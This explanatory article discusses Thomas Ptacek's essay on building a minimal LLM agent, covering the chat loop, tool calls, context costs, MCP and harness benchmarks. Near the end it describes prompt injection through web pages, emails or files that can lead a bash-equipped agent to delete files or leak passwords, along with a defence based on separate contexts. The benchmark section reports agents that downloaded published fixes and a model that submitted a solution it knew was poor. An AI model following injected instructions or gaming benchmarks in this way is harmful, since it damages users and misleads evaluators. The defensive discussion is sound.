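# Thomas Ptacek's "You Should Write An Agent": how a simple LLM agent works and what building one teaches

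## The post, its argument and the chat program it starts from

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (LLM) in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file or running a command. Programmers mostly use agents as finished products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the code editor Cursor. On 6 November 2025, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek published *You Should Write An Agent* on the blog of Fly.io, a cloud hosting company. He urges programmers to write a small agent themselves, whatever they think of the technology, and includes the code for one, which starts as a chat program of about fifteen lines of Python.

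Ptacek is a vulnerability researcher, which means he looks for flaws in software that an attacker could use. In his short biography, *Thomas H. Ptacek*, last updated in 2021, he says he has worked in software security since 1995 and co-founded two security firms, Matasano Security and Latacora, before becoming a developer at Fly.io. He also contributed to the Cryptopals challenges, 56 exercises based on real flaws in cryptography, so he already had experience teaching through exercises.

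Before the November post, Ptacek published *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* on 2 June 2025. It was a combative defence of LLMs for programming only; on art, music and writing, he was inclined to believe the sceptics. *19 posts tagged “thomas-ptacek”*, by the developer and blogger Simon Willison, quotes a comment Ptacek made as people responded. He wanted less to persuade people than to disrupt an "unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments" about how the technology works. He had also claimed in June that a programmer could write an effective coding agent in a weekend, and in November he set out to show it. The November post was less combative and drew less attention, though still a considerable amount. Plushcap's *Fly.io on HN* lists 1,066 points for it on the programmers' forum Hacker News, against 2,356 for the June post.

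### Two reasons to write one

Agents are a big idea, Ptacek argues, and a programmer should want to be right about them without having to like them. He addresses "haters" and "stans" (devoted fans) alike, and congratulates any sceptic who comes away with sharper arguments against LLMs. His other reason, which he thinks more persuasive, is that writing an agent is incredibly easy. He calls it the most surprising programming experience of his career. What surprised him was how little work it took and how much he learned from it; he says outright that he is not in awe of what agents can do. (He later sounded more impressed. By April 2026, as Willison records, he was predicting that coding agents would drastically change the practice and economics of exploit development within months.)

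Neither reason quite supports the conclusion on its own. Someone who wants to be right about agents could settle for reading about them, and plenty of easy things aren't worth doing. The argument also depends on a comparison Ptacek makes at the top of the post. Some technologies, such as Amazon's storage service S3, are like boiling water, where hearing the recipe is enough. Others are like riding a bicycle, which people only think they understand until they try. He puts agents in the second group. That is a claim about how people learn, so the shortness of the code can't prove it, but anyone can check how easy an agent is to write by typing in the program.

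Others had already made the point that agents are easy to build. Thorsten Ball's *How to Build an Agent* (2025), published nearly seven months before Ptacek's post, walks readers through writing a code-editing agent in Go. The agent takes fewer than 400 lines, most of which Ball calls boilerplate, and gives the model three tools (functions it can ask the program to run) for reading a file, listing a directory and editing a file. Geoffrey Huntley's workshop *how to build a coding agent* (2025) also uses Go and adds tools for running shell commands and searching code. Huntley describes the agent as 300 lines "running in a loop".

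These line counts are hard to compare, since Ball needs 90 lines of Go for a working chat program that does the same thing as Ptacek's 15 lines of Python. It is more telling that Ball and Huntley were both working on Amp, Sourcegraph's commercial coding agent, when they said publicly that the core of such a product is a few hundred lines, though Ball added that the rest of Amp took "elbow grease". Huntley even said that there is "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop a competitor from copying it. People seldom say that about their own product unless they believe it, though it is also a good way to attract programmers to a workshop.

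The day after Ptacek's post appeared, Willison agreed with him in a note also titled *You should write an agent* (2025). He called the simple agent loop the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the one-line program that beginners traditionally write first in a new programming language. He was praising the loop as an exercise, not as a product.

### Is it an advertisement?

One reader objected that the post was a sales pitch for Fly.io and OpenAI, both of which charge for their services. Ptacek replied that the post contained nothing about Fly.io's service and that he had not used Fly.io in writing it.

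The code supports Ptacek's claim. It imports OpenAI's library and runs in a terminal on the reader's own machine, so OpenAI earns the money each time somebody tries it. Other readers pointed out that a small free model on a home computer is good enough for an exercise of this size, so even paying OpenAI is avoidable.

Fly.io does have a commercial interest in people writing agents, however, and this has become plainer since the post. In January 2026 the company launched Sprites, disposable cloud computers where a coding agent can work without endangering anything else, and Ptacek wrote the post explaining their design. By September 2026 the headline on Fly.io's home page was *Computers for agents*. It seems fair to discount his enthusiasm a little for that, but readers need not take his word that an agent is easy to write, because they can test the claim in an evening.

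### The fifteen lines

The program is short because the difficult part, the LLM, runs elsewhere. An LLM takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Willison's March 2026 guide, *How coding agents work*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Willison's unfinished sentence is six tokens long. Companies that run models charge by the token and limit how many a model can handle at once.

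A chat uses the same operation. The input is formatted as a dialogue, with labels showing who wrote what, and it ends where the assistant's next line should come. The model continues the text, and that continuation is the reply.

Ptacek's program reaches the model, OpenAI's GPT-5, through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Each request is an API call. Here it travels over the internet to OpenAI's servers, and the reply comes back the same way. Apart from the setup, the program holds one thing, a list named `context`, which is empty at the start. Each time the user types a line, three things happen:

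1. The program adds the line to the end of the list, with the label "user".
2. It sends the whole list to the model.
3. It adds the model's reply to the end of the list, with the label "assistant", and prints it.

Then the program waits for the user to type another line. Ten of its fifteen lines of code do this work, and the other five read the keyboard and print to the screen.

The second step matters most. The program has to send the whole list every time, including the user's earlier messages and the model's replies, because the model is stateless, which means it keeps nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI describes each request as independent in its documentation, and Ball makes the same point about Anthropic's server, which receives the full conversation on every turn of his Go program. Suppose a user asks what 2+2 is and then types "Are you sure?". If the program sent only the second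 message, the model would not have the original question or its own answer.

Kevin Yank demonstrates this in *How to Build an Agent in JavaScript*, where he rebuilds Ball's agent. He first runs it without the list, and the model cannot recall his name, even though he gave it in the previous request. Then he adds an array that stores the messages and sends the whole array with each request, and the model can give his name. The model itself has not changed, so the memory must be in the array.

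Ptacek describes the conversation as "an illusion we cast, on ourselves". His program maintains it by resending all the earlier messages with each call. The first call sends one message, the second sends three (question, answer, question) and the third sends five. In general, the *n*th call sends 2*n* − 1 messages, and *n* calls together send *n*². After ten questions, the user has typed ten messages and the program has sent a hundred. Since companies charge for input as well as output, each question in a long chat costs more than the last, although many companies discount text that a model has processed recently.

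The list of strings that Ptacek calls the "context window" is, strictly, the context, meaning everything the program sends in one call. OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting both input and output.

OpenAI will now store the conversation on its own servers if the programmer prefers, so that the program sends only the new message and an identifier for the earlier ones. The model is still stateless. OpenAI's software gives it the earlier messages again on each call, and OpenAI still bills for all their tokens. Ptacek's version is better for a learner because the list of messages is visible in the program.

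The fifteen-line program stores only the visible text of each reply. Models such as GPT-5 can generate working notes, usually called reasoning, before they write that text, and OpenAI advises programmers who keep their own list of messages to send those notes back along with everything else. Without them, the program's record of what the model produced is slightly incomplete, though this hardly matters for a chat about sums.

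### Alph and Ralph

Since the conversation is only a list, a program can keep two of them, as Ptacek's next example does. One list opens with an instruction that the model is Alph and only tells the truth, and the other with an instruction that it is Ralph and only tells lies. The program adds each line the user types to both lists, then picks one list at random, sends it to the model, and adds the reply to both.

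In Ptacek's trial run, the user asks who is there, and the program prints "I'm not Ralph." The user then asks whether it is Alph, and it prints that it is. It prints 4 when asked for 2+2, but when the user asks whether it is sure, it prints "Absolutely—it's 5."

Ptacek doesn't print which list the program picked at each turn, but if the model followed its instructions, readers can work out some of the picks. The first two answers, "I'm not Ralph" and "I'm Alph", could each have come from a truthful Alph or a lying Ralph. For the sum, the answer 4 must have come from the truthful list and the answer 5 from the lying one.

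By the fourth question the program had switched to the list that began with the instruction to lie. Further down, that list also contained the question about 2+2 and the answer 4, labeled "assistant", with nothing to show that the answer was Alph's and not the liar's. As with any list, the model produced a plausible next line, and "Absolutely—it's 5" is a plausible reply from an assistant that tells only lies, has just answered 4, and is asked whether it is sure.

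The contradiction depends on the program writing each reply into both lists. If it had written Alph's answers only into Alph's list, Ralph's would have contained an unanswered question about 2+2 followed by "Are you sure?", and the reply would probably have made little sense. Because both lists hold the full exchange, the user seems to be talking to one speaker who has changed its mind, although no speaker persisted from one question to the next. A user who repeats the last two questions should see the answer flip about half the time, because two coin tosses disagree that often.

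The example needs only a second list to show that the programmer decides what the model receives, including what it has supposedly said before.

### What the program still lacks

Ptacek admits that many practitioners would not call any of this an agent. He holds himself to the definition Willison gives in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison had avoided the word for a couple of years because everybody seemed to mean something different by it, and he once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. By September 2025 he thought that people who build with LLMs had mostly agreed on a meaning.

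The tools are actions that the model can request and the surrounding program executes. In the loop, the program feeds each result back to the model so that it can continue. The goal provides a stopping point. Willison considered specifying that a user sets the goal but decided against it, because in some systems another model does. He sets aside the business use of "agent" to mean a replacement for a member of staff, an idea he calls science fiction. He was still using almost the same definition in 2026, in *What is agentic engineering?*

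Ball's definition of an agent is stricter in that the LLM's tools must let it *modify* something outside its context window. Read literally, this excludes a program that can only look things up.

Ptacek reduces Willison's sentence to two conditions, that an LLM runs in a loop and that it uses tools. He counts the first as met, which is a little generous. His loop runs once for each line the user types and then waits, whereas Willison means a loop that runs on the results of tools, with no person in between. The program plainly fails the second condition. GPT-5 could answer with a valid request to read a file or test a network connection, but the fifteen-line program could only print the request and add it to the list.

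## From chat program to agent: tools, context limits and MCP

Ptacek turns the chat program into an agent by giving it one tool, `ping`. This standard network command sends small packets of data to another computer and times the replies. He adds a description of the tool, a function that runs it, and a loop.

### The tool and the loop

Ptacek writes the tool's description in JSON, a text format for structured data. It contains the name, a short explanation ("ping some host on the internet") and one required parameter, `host`, for a hostname or IP address. He calls it an "obnoxious JSON blob" and the only complicated part. The program sends the description to OpenAI with every call, along with the list of messages.

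The function is ordinary Python. It takes a host, runs the computer's ping command with five packets, and returns the output. If the command fails, the function returns the error as text, so the model receives it like any other result and can try something else.

When the model requests a ping, the program receives a structured item containing the tool's name, the arguments and a call ID. The program takes the host from the arguments and runs `ping` on it. It then adds the model's request and the result to the context, both with the same call ID. A reply can contain several requests, and the call IDs match each result to its request.

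After that the program calls the model again with the longer list, and it keeps going until the model replies without requesting a tool:

```
add the user's line to the context
repeat:
    send the context and the tool descriptions to the model
    add any reasoning in the reply to the context
    for each tool call in the reply:
        run the function with the arguments given
        add the call and its result to the context
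until the reply contains no tool call
add the reply's text to the context and print it
```

This loop meets Willison's definition of an agent. The code doesn't limit how many times it repeats, but Ptacek told a reader that the model soon stops by itself and that his bigger problem has been getting GPT-5 to use its tools enough. Because there is only one tool, the code ignores the name of the tool the model requests. Adding a second would require another line or two to pick the right function.

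Commercial agents use the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it as the core of Codex, the OpenAI coding agent Bolin works on.

### One question about Google

Ptacek types "describe our connectivity to google" and gets back a short report on three addresses: google.com, www.google.com and 8.8.8.8 (a Google server that looks up internet names). None of his code picks those addresses. He then adds a line of code that logs each tool call, asks again, and sees three pings.

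Suppose the model requested them one at a time. Leaving out any reasoning items, the context would grow like this:

| Model call | What the program then adds to the context | Items in the context |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The user's question | 1 |
| First | A request to ping google.com, and the result | 3 |
| Second | A request to ping www.google.com, and the result | 5 |
| Third | A request to ping 8.8.8.8, and the result | 7 |
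| Fourth | The written answer | 8 |

The run may not have happened this way. The model could have requested all three pings in one reply, for two model calls in total, or split them two and one, for three. The finished list would contain the same eight items in the same order, because the code puts each result directly after its request. The log therefore shows only that the run took between two and four calls.

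The model chose which hosts to ping and chose to stop after three. The code set each ping to five packets with no other options, since the model could only fill in `host`. Ptacek said later that in serious code he would let the model use all of ping's options (on an isolated machine, in case one of them could run other code), and that the model might then have come up with a better test.

The report slightly overstates the data. It describes 8.8.8.8 as "very stable", presumably based on five packets, and describes the overall results as showing "minimal jitter" (variation in delay), although the times for google.com ranged from 28.3 to 60.1 milliseconds.

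### What the API hides

One reader felt that the example skipped the interesting part, the conversion between structured data and tokens. Ptacek's program sends a JSON description of a tool and gets back a structured request, but the model only takes in and produces tokens. OpenAI's API converts between the two, out of the programmer's sight.

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the server converts the tool descriptions to a syntax the model was trained on and inserts them into the system message. This message is a block of instructions that the model receives with the conversation. The descriptions use tokens like any other text, and OpenAI bills for them.

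OpenAI has published one such syntax, called harmony, for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Under a heading "Tools", each tool appears as a comment describing it, followed by a line of code with its name and arguments, so Ptacek's `ping` would take up a few lines. Special markers separate the parts of the conversation, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists tokens that OpenAI added to the models' vocabulary for this purpose. The model writes its tool calls in the same format. Ordinary software then finds the markers, extracts the name and arguments, and passes them on.

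The model writes calls in this form because its developers trained it to. Ronacher (2025) explains in *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts* that reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outputs, encourages a model to emit a call wherever one would be appropriate. A model can depend heavily on the format it was trained with. OpenAI warns, for example, that gpt-oss will not work correctly without harmony. But the choice of format is fairly arbitrary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, was trained on all nine combinations of three formats for tool descriptions and three for calls. Its developers chose Markdown, a simple text markup, for the descriptions because it took about 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON.

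Programmers who run an open model can see all this directly. In the experiments in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), the open models received the tool description, the request and the result as one long text. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's API assembled the equivalent itself.

The reader was right that the API hides something. Part of it is formatting and parsing, which a programmer could write. Another reader had done so two years earlier in a 25-line PHP agent, which got an older model to reply in a fixed format. The other part is the training that makes the requests dependable, which nobody could reproduce in an evening. Ptacek makes the same distinction when he says that a reader could not replicate the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that Claude Code, the program around it, is "completely in your grasp".

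### What a long run costs

An agent resends its context on every call, as the chat program does, but the list grows faster because tool results can be long. Say the first call sends *c* tokens (instructions, tool descriptions and the question) and each step adds *d* more. The second call sends *c* + *d*, the third *c* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *N* calls, the total input is

*Nc* + *dN*(*N* − 1)/2.

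With *c* = 1,000, *d* = 2,000 and *N* = 20, the total is 400,000 tokens, though the last call contains only 39,000. Doubling the number of calls to 40 quadruples the total to 1.6 million.

Bolin acknowledges the same quadratic growth in Codex. OpenAI reduces the cost by caching. If a new request begins with an exact copy of an earlier one, the server reuses the work it has already done on that part. *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI* (2026) puts the saving at up to 90% of the input cost. In the example, 39,000 tokens are sent for the first time and the other 361,000 are repeats. If every repeat got the full discount, the input would cost as much as about 75,000 uncached tokens, less than a fifth of the original cost.

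The discount depends on keeping the beginning of the list unchanged. If the program changes an early item, the server has to process everything after it again. So when the user moves to another folder, Codex adds a new message about the move instead of editing the old one.

Cached tokens still take up room in the context window, so the twentieth call is 39,000 tokens long whatever it costs. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's notes on the problem, warns that even a window of 1,047,576 tokens can fill up.

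### Managing the context

Long contexts cause trouble well before the window is full. Ptacek says that past some threshold the whole system becomes "nondeterministically stupider". Willison (2025) credits another name for this, "context rot", to a Hacker News commenter who noticed it at around 100,000 tokens with Google's Gemini 2.5. *Don't trust large context windows* (2026), a programmer's note, gives the same figure regardless of the advertised window. The agent in the example would pass 100,000 tokens on its 51st call.

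Neither source measured anything, and the second took the figure from a video. Another developer has found that recent versions of Anthropic's Opus work fine beyond 100,000 tokens, but still tries to stay under 200,000. The threshold probably varies with the model and the contents of the context, so 100,000 is at best a rough warning.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that too many tools can confuse a model even when they all fit in its context window. In June 2025, Willison cited research that found some models start to have trouble at about 20 tools. In one test that Hacker News readers discussed, the small model Llama 3.1 8B failed with 46 tools and succeeded with 19, although the window was big enough for all 46. OpenAI still suggests starting with fewer than 20, but calls this "just a soft suggestion".

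"Context engineering" means deciding what goes into the context and what comes out. Ptacek thinks "prompt engineering" is silly, and he expected to think the same of context engineering until he wrote an agent. He now calls it a "straightforwardly legible programming problem". The context is a list that the programmer can edit, and everything in it takes up part of the context window.

His main example is sub-agents. They can seem like an advanced feature of Claude Code, but a program makes one just by starting a new list and calling the model with it. Suppose the 20-call task divides into four parts of five calls each. Each sub-agent sends 25,000 tokens, so the four send 100,000. A main agent that hands out the parts and gets back short summaries, adding 500 tokens per step, makes five calls and sends another 10,000. The total falls from 400,000 to 110,000, and no single call exceeds 9,000.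 However, the main agent has only the summaries, so it lacks any detail a sub-agent left out unless somebody asks for it.

A program can also shorten its list of messages by summarising them. Codex first did this in a way simple enough for a beginner to write. The user typed a command, the model summarised the conversation, and the summary replaced the old messages. Codex now does this automatically through an OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, so the programmer can no longer read everything in the context.

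Ptacek's own agent has a tool called `lobotomize`, which shows the model a short summary and token count for each entry in its context and lets it delete entries that are no longer useful. He reports that the model will run a series of huge log searches, fill the context window, and then delete old results to make space for more. Another programmer who tried something similar, with tools to shrink and restore messages, hadn't yet got it to work properly.

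These are all simple operations on a list, so Ptacek is right that the code is ordinary. Knowing which operation to use is harder. Deleting an old entry makes room but loses the caching discount on everything after it, and a summary may omit a fact that matters later. Ptacek lists how to allocate tokens among the open problems of agent design. He says nobody knows what works best without trying it, though he estimates that each try takes about 30 minutes.

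### The argument over MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect outside tools to an agent that someone else wrote. A company such as GitHub provides an MCP server, which supplies tool descriptions and carries out the calls, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it. Ptacek points out that `ping` worked without MCP. He calls MCP only "a way of getting your own tools into code you don't control", and people who write their own agent already control the code.

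Ptacek objects most to the design MCP encourages, a single context with a single set of tools. In his own program, he can give each sub-agent only the tools it needs.

Others objected to the number of tokens MCP tools use. Willison (2025), in *too many model context protocol servers and LLM allocations*, reported Huntley's August 2025 estimate that a coding agent such as Amp or Cursor had about 176,000 usable tokens in a 200,000-token window after its own instructions. GitHub's MCP server, with 93 tools, used 55,000 of them, or nearly a third. Unless an agent can load tools later, it resends their descriptions on every call. Over 20 calls, that adds 1.1 million tokens, compared with 400,000 for everything else in the earlier example.

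Willison's alternative was GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. The leading models can already use it, so an agent that can run commands needs almost no extra tokens. Jeremy Daer, a programmer whom Willison quoted in January 2026, added that when one step depends on another, agents are more accurate with command-line tools than with direct calls to a web service. Ronacher stopped using the MCP server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, partly because it took up about 8,000 tokens. He replaced it with a "skill", a short note in the context that points to a file of instructions, which the model reads only when a task requires them. He says the skill is probably quite buggy.

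Huntley's figure is now out of date. By December 2025 Anthropic had a way to keep tool descriptions out of the context until the model looks for them, and OpenAI now offers the same for GPT-5.4 and later models. An agent that uses this method no longer has to fill a third of its context window with GitHub's tool descriptions. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, based on conversations with OpenAI engineers, includes the method among the techniques behind Codex in July 2026.

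MCP's defenders also have arguments unrelated to token counts. One reader told Ptacek that useful assistants will combine several agents written in different languages, and that without a shared protocol programmers would have to invent a new connection for each system. Ptacek granted that even someone with a home-made agent might want MCP for tools that other people have built, a point he had left out of the post to keep the argument clear. Sean Lynch, in a Hacker News comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, sees MCP's real value in keeping the login process outside the agent's context. The access key then never has to appear in the text the model receives.

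In March 2026, Fly.io released an MCP server for Sprites, its disposable cloud computers, and announced it with visible reluctance. sysdesign-wiki's summary of the post, *Unfortunately, Sprites Now Speak MCP*, quotes the company as calling MCP "the wrong way to extend the capabilities of an agent" in 2026. Fly.io preferred command-line tools, which an agent can explore one command at a time, and recommended MCP for agents that can't run commands. It also argued that filling the context with tool descriptions misleads the model about which tools matter to the user. The post sounds like Ptacek, and sysdesign-wiki credits him, but Plushcap credits Kurt Mackey, so it is safer to treat it as the company's view.

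In a reply to *Sprites Now Speak MCP*, the announcement on Fly.io's forum, an early user of the server described an agent that struggled to write "Hello World" to a file. The server's tool for running commands didn't interpret symbols such as `>`, which normally sends output to a file, and one attempt created a folder named `test.txt`. The agent eventually wrote the file with a tool meant for starting services. The fault was mostly in the command tool, not in MCP. In a home-made agent, the user could have fixed the function, but the user didn't control the server's code and could only report the problem.

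Fly.io has since rewritten its post as *Your Agent Speaks MCP. Give It a Computer*, with an update from November 2026. The company still thinks putting thirty tool descriptions into a context is a bad idea. It no longer counts this against MCP, because the protocol governs how an agent connects to a tool and logs in, while the agent's designer can decide separately when the model receives the tool's description. Fly.io's plugin for Claude Code uses an MCP server but initially adds only about a sentence to the context.

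The new position is more accurate and also suits Fly.io's business. The company wants its computers to work with agents that other companies wrote, which is the only use for MCP that Ptacek originally accepted. Someone writing a ping agent at home doesn't need MCP, at least until they want a tool that someone else maintains.

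## Is so small a program enough? Benchmarks and practice

Ptacek says a programmer could write their own Claude Code, though not the model it uses. Claude Code is a harness, the program that keeps a model's context, runs its tools and calls it repeatedly. If he is right, a home-made harness should do about as well as a commercial one when both use the same model. Researchers can test this, because a team at Princeton and Stanford has written a harness nearly as simple as his and many people have run it.

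### A hundred lines and a shell

The harness, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of about 100 lines of Python, plus some more to reach the model and run commands. Its only tool is bash, a command-line shell, which the model can use to search files, edit them and run tests. Lieret and Jimenez (2026), in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, explain that the program adds every step to a single list and never shortens it. It runs each command separately with `subprocess.run`, the Python function that Ptacek uses for `ping`, so changing folder in one command does not affect the next. The same team's earlier harness, from 2024, had special tools. The team now thinks that better models have made much of that unnecessary.

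The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported to open-source projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the problem is fixed. In 2025 mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of the problems with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in its own harness, which it never released.

The models have improved a great deal since then. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table last updated in September, lists 88 results, all but four obtained with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5, the model in Ptacek's code, solves 69.0% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 97.0%, and the weakest model solves 7.8%. The harness is the same each time, so these differences come from the models, as one would expect from Ptacek's claim.

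Vals AI also ran two of the models in their developers' own harnesses:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |

The small harness is ahead both times, but some of that could be luck. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For two independent scores, the squared standard errors add up to the squared standard error of the gap. For Opus 4.8 the gap is 2.8 points with a standard error of 2.1, which is small enough to be noise. For GPT 5.5 it is 6.2 points with a standard error of 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that big, about 2.4 standard errors,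 in less than 2% of comparisons.

This calculation is rough. Both runs attempted the same 500 tasks, so they aren't really independent, and a task-by-task comparison would probably have a smaller error. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites ten reruns of one unchanged setup on this benchmark whose scores differed by as much as 6 points. Both models also finished about four times as fast in their developers' harnesses, at half the cost or less, so they may have been set to do less work per task there. The table is no evidence that the commercial harnesses solve more, and only weak evidence that they solve less.

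SWE-bench Verified also makes a small program look more capable than it is. Annotators judged that 455 of the 500 tasks would take a person less than an hour, and every task comes with tests. Vals AI has stopped running new models on it because the best ones now solve nearly every task.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It mostly uses two general-purpose harnesses of its own, and some people doubt its results because they expect products such as Claude Code to do much better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, so neither was clearly better. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in a more elaborate METR harness in only 14.5%.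 That harness uses several model calls to propose and rate each action, so only the Opus result bears directly on a program like Ptacek's.

METR adds that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when no user was present.

Liu and Han ran a larger comparison of seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode. They cut off internet access because most of the agents had downloaded the published fix in early runs. They also reran the same setups unchanged to measure how much results vary between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each harness came first with two of the models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh. Changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the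 same harness, while changing the model altered 26%.

With only 45 tasks, the test would fail to detect even a 13-point difference half the time. But Liu and Han ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks, where Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. They also ran Claude Opus 5 with a year-old release of Claude Code, and on the hard tasks it scored within one task of its result with the current version.

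The pattern is similar on SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose 642 tasks often require changes to several files. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Two of the models' scores varied by less than two points across harnesses. The third model, Inkling, solved 91.6% in OpenCode, 89.9% in mini-SWE-agent and 84.1% in Pi. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three other models on 36 long AI research tasks. The harness barely changed the best result from three attempts but had some effect on the average, so it affected consistency more than what the models could achieve.

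### When the harness matters

Some differences between harnesses are large. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model 169 tasks and a context window of 20,480 tokens. The model completely solved 43 tasks with the full conversation in the context, and 72 when the harness shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the model stalled or repeated itself. Neither mini-SWE-agent nor Ptacek's program does any of this. That would matter more to someone running an open model with a small window on a laptop than to someone paying for GPT-5.

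A gap between harnesses can also have a small cause. Companies and harnesses limit the length of a single model response, and Qwen3.8-27B often hit that limit in Liu and Han's tests. When it did, Claude Code asked the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, so 34 of its runs on the larger task set ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. OpenCode finished 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with that model, though with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks. The missing code is only a few lines, but a programmer has to notice the problem first.

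Harnesses seem to have mattered more when models were weaker. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%.

That trend could reverse if companies train models to work in one particular harness. In *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, Willison quotes Meta as saying that it trained the model together with its own coding agent, including on sub-agents and compaction (shortening the context). A model trained this way might not use some of its skills in a home-made harness because it only learned to use them in another one. Claude shows no sign of this yet. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

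The harness can change the cost far more than the score. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, while the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points. They tested only 50 tasks, and the harnesses may count tokens differently. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive harness cost anywhere from a few percent more than the cheapest to four times as much, depending on the model.

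A smaller harness doesn't always use fewer tokens. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104. Because it resends a growing list of messages at each step, it used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

### The loop is easy, the rest is hard

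People who build agents for a living tend to agree with Ptacek about the loop but not about the rest of the design. Two weeks after his post, Ronacher (2025), in *Agent Design Is Still Hard*, granted that the basic design is "just a loop" and then described problems with his own agent. It reports to the user by calling a tool that sends an email, but sometimes the model finishes without calling it. The program now tracks whether the email was sent and, if it wasn't, prompts the model to send it.

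Ronacher's agent relies heavily on reminders. After a tool call, the program can add a note to the result about the overall goal or about something that has changed in the meantime. In an extreme example, Claude Code's to-do tool only returns the task list the model has just written, but Ronacher finds that this keeps the model on course better than stating the tasks once at the start.

None of these fixes takes much code. Finding out whether they help is harder, and Ronacher considers testing the hardest problem of all. An agent's behaviour depends on so much of its surroundings that he can't test it separately, as he could a single prompt, and he had found no method he was happy with. This complicates Ptacek's estimate that each design idea takes 30 minutes to try. Half an hour may be enough to write the code, but the programmer also needs to find out whether the agent got better. Somebody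 writing an agent to answer customers' emails starts with no equivalent of the 500 tasks with tests that SWE-bench supplies.

rbren, a developer of the open-source agent OpenHands, says more bluntly that "it's not actually that easy". rbren lists compaction, planning, custom tools, security and sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment where it can do little damage) among the things that are hard to get right. rbren was about to launch a kit that supplies them, and so had a reason to stress the difficulty.

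The benchmarks offer some evidence on compaction and planning. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks because it never shortens its message list, but the other harnesses failed most of those tasks too. Claude Code prompts the model to keep to-do lists on long tasks, but did no better than METR's simple loop. In one run, Opus 4.5 completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The benchmarks provide no evidence on security because the agents work in disposable environments with nothing worth stealing.

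### Giving it bash

Ptacek invites readers to imagine what their agent will do with bash, and says they could find out in less than ten minutes. An agent with bash can run any command its user's account allows, so it can fix a program, but it can also delete the user's files or send their passwords to a stranger.

Someone can also cause this deliberately through prompt injection, by hiding an instruction in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a file. The program puts that material into the context as tokens, like everything else there, and the model may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had typed it. Labeling the text as a tool result helps, but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it only as information.

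Ptacek's partial answer is to use separate contexts with separate tools. Suppose an agent handles customers' messages. One context reads the message and has no tools, and another can look up orders but never receives the message. The program passes only an order number between them, after checking that it is a number. An instruction hidden in the message can make the first context misread it, but can't reach the database. If the program passes a written summary instead, the summary may include the instruction. In *You Should Write An Agent*, Ptacek says only that separation makes LLM security "interesting", and warns that people should back away slowly from anything a vulnerability researcher describes that way.

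Separation also depends on narrow tools, and bash is about as broad as a tool can be. A commenter on *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* would replace most shell commands with specific tools for searching, editing and web access, each subject to permissions. This may reduce performance less than one would expect. When Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code but left its other tools, its score on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task.

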